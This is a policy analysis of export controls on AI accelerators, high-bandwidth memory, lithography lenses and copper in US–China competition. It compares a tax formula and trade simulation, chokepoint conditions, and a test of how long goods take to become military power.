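Actual estimates for semiconductors are much lower than in the illustration. The average semiconductor code has a military use score of about 1.5%. With a weight of 1 and no domestic cost, that gives an export tax of about 1.5%, compared with 129% for tanks. The weight would have to be about 67 before the formula led to a complete ban. A government that could only choose between free sale and a ban might choose the ban at a lower weight, but the average military use of semiconductors is still a weak argument for banning AI chips. Supporters of a ban need to show that accelerators are much more useful to an army, or much harder to replace, than ordinary chips.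 They could also argue that losing accelerators slows innovation, an effect the formula leaves out.

Licensing lets officials refuse a military laboratory and approve an online shop, which neither free sale nor a ban allows. A limit on quantity can also raise the price abroad much as a tax would, though the seller keeps the extra money. The condition that caps H200 shipments to China at half of the seller's American shipments could have this effect if Chinese demand were high enough.

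### A simulated US–China conflict

Alekseev and Lin built a model of the United States, China and the rest of the world to estimate how much trade policy could change the military balance. In the model, each government values its citizens' consumption and its chance of winning a conflict. They inferred the value of winning from 2018 military budgets, assuming that a government spends on its forces until another dollar there is worth no more than a dollar left to households. In their main estimate, winning is worth 2.5 times annual US output to the United States and 1.4 times annual US output to China.

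| Policy | Gain in home military strength relative to the rival | Change in the rival's consumption relative to home |
|---|---|---|
| US export taxes, acting alone | 1.7% | −1.5% |
| Chinese export taxes, acting alone | 2.1% | −4.9% |

If the US and its allies set export taxes jointly, American policy has about three times the effect of China's. Reshipping through third countries cuts the effects by more than half, even though the indirect route is twice as expensive in the model.

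Stockpiles weaken trade policy because a tax affects only new purchases. If an army already has most of the equipment it will fight with, raising the price of this year's purchases barely changes its total strength.

Industrial policy that uses taxes and subsidies to move resources from export industries to the defence sector shifts the military balance by 11%, more than five times as much as either country's export taxes, while changing relative consumption by only 0.7%. The effect is larger mainly because most defence production is domestic, so a government can affect nearly all of its own military's suppliers but only the small part of its rival's supply that crosses the border.

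### The assumptions behind the simulation

The military effect of export taxes depends heavily on whether the rival can protect its military budget. The main results assume that this budget is a fixed share of household income. If the rival's government can instead raise taxes freely, the military gain falls to 0.3% and households bear most of the loss. Those figures appear to be for American policy. Beijing would probably protect the PLA's budget in a crisis, so 0.3% may be closer to the truth than the 1.7% in the main results.

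The estimated value of winning also varies a lot with how much existing equipment the model includes. For the United States, it is 36% of annual output excluding stockpiles, 180% with American stockpiles, and about 250% with allies' stockpiles as well. Alekseev and Lin chose the highest figure partly because security had worsened since 2018.

The model's treatment of substitution is a bigger problem for AI chips. It uses the same few elasticities for every product, so it treats an H200 and a T-shirt as equally hard to replace. It also assumes that manufacturers can always use somewhat more of one input to make up for less of another. If a factory loses half of an input that accounts for 5% of its costs, its output falls by about 3% under this assumption. But output would fall by 50% if the product needed a fixed amount of the input, as an Ascend 950DT needs a certain amount of high-bandwidth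 memory (HBM). The simulation therefore mostly fails to capture chokepoints, which are the main reason for controlling chips and the machines that make them.

The results also cover taxes on exports in general, not a ban on one product. Each government in the model cares very little about consumption in the other country, so it sets taxes partly to make money at the rival's expense. The 1.7% is therefore a poor estimate of what chip controls achieve. The comparisons between policies are more useful, especially the large gain from acting with allies, which doesn't depend on modeling chips correctly.

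### Checking whether a chokepoint is real

Dallas argues in *Rethinking Export Controls*, a Wilson Center paper, that cutting off a tool works only under two conditions. The tool must be part of a linear supply chain, in which each stage depends on the one before, and the target must need the chain's final product to achieve its aim. Officials often judge a chokepoint by market share instead, so cutting off a tool looks like a strong threat if American companies sell most of the world's supply.

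American companies have a large share of the market for chip-design software. If an army can get a certain targeting system only by having a new chip designed, losing the software stops the project. But if it can run the system on an older chip, the American market share makes an export control on the software look stronger than it is, which Dallas calls a "mirage" chokepoint.

Companies also develop advanced technology together through joint research, shared standards and open-source software. Chip factories work closely with design-software companies even when neither buys from the other. Controlling a list of products does little to limit this exchange of knowledge. Controls can reduce American companies' sales and may also cut them off from a Chinese customer's suppliers and users, who are a source of ideas.

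The target can respond by redesigning its product or finding another way to the same goal. Huawei appears to have redesigned the Ascend 950PR to use slower memory, while SMIC printed advanced chips on older machines. Both workarounds made the chips worse or more expensive, so a chokepoint can be worth controlling even if the target can get around it. Dallas's conditions are good for identifying weak controls, but a government still has to estimate how much worse or more expensive a workaround would make the product.

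### How long a good takes to become military power

In work published by the MIT Security Studies Program, Mariya Grinberg studies why countries often keep trading with their enemies during a war. She argues that a government allows a sale if the enemy will need longer to turn the good into military strength than the war is likely to last. A government may also allow trade that is too important to its own economy to give up. In the First World War, for example, Britain licensed imports of German hosiery needles because its textile industry depended on them.

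British export bans in that war moved up the supply chain as officials realised how long the fighting would last. Britain banned exports to the enemy of military saddles at the start, of the leather for them in October 1914 and of the metal fittings in July 1915. Firms could sell harness-making machines until December 1917. On average, officials banned finished goods after about nine months of war and raw materials after about a year and a half.

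US sanctions on Russia followed a similar order after 2022. According to Grinberg, Washington expected Russia to win quickly and began with measures meant to punish it. As the war continued, Washington restricted goods for defence production, then parts such as those for steam turbines, and after about 15 months raw materials such as rubber. This order fits her explanation, but officials may also have started with the goods that were easiest to identify or cheapest to give up.

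Her test needs adapting for peacetime controls, because a rival can use the years before a war to prepare. A good matters if it can add to the rival's strength before the end of a possible war. If a war began in 2030 and lasted a year, a machine sold in 2027 would have four years to become useful, while the same machine sold on the first day of the war would have only one.

This makes raw materials less urgent during a short war, and Grinberg argues that American policymakers overestimate both China's economic leverage in a crisis and their own. Her argument is more convincing for steel than for magnets that a factory needs this month to finish missiles already on the assembly line, so a good's place in the supply chain is only a rough guide to how soon an army can use it.

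### Applying the tests to four inputs

The table applies all three tests to inputs for Chinese military AI. The entries are rough judgements, because nobody has measured the military share or the elasticity for products this specific.

| Input | Tax formula (Alekseev and Lin) | Chokepoint conditions (Dallas) | Time to military use (Grinberg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator, such as the H200 | Small military share, but Chinese chips are weaker: some restriction, more at a high security weight | Met for training the largest models, not for drones or small published models | Weeks to run an existing model, months to train a new one |
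| HBM | Similar military share, with few suppliers: at least as strong a case as the accelerator | Met for the Ascend 950DT, apparently not for the 950PR | Up to a few months more than an accelerator |
| Lens for a lithography machine | Lower military share, but very few makers: a strong case if the makers' governments agree | Met for new machines, while existing ones keep running | Years in a new machine, perhaps weeks as a spare part |
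| Copper | Very low military share, with many sellers: almost no restriction | An army needs it, but no seller controls the supply | Months for ammunition, longer for a new data centre |

HBM scores high on the tax formula because nearly all of it goes into accelerators and similar chips. Moving a control up from the accelerator to its memory therefore loses little of the military share, and the buyer has fewer alternatives. Copper is the opposite case. If 3 cents of each dollar of copper sales reached the foreign military and 5 cents came back in imported goods, the formula with a weight of 1 would give a small subsidy instead of a tax.

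The tests' results differ most for the lens. A new lithography machine can't add much to the PLA's strength in a war next year, so by Grinberg's test, controls on it could wait. In a war in the 2030s, the machine might matter more than accelerators sold today, because those will be old by then and the machine could still be making new ones. Controlling spare lenses is more urgent than controlling new machines, since spare lenses can keep an existing production line running.

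The tax formula also counts only the costs to the country that sets the tax. ASML is Dutch and buys its lenses from Zeiss, a German company, so Washington could favour a strict control even if Germany and the Netherlands lost most of the sales. If the allies chose a control together, they would have to count those losses too, and they might settle on a weaker one. Washington could offer to share the cost. Under the MATCH Act, it would instead threaten to impose its own rules.
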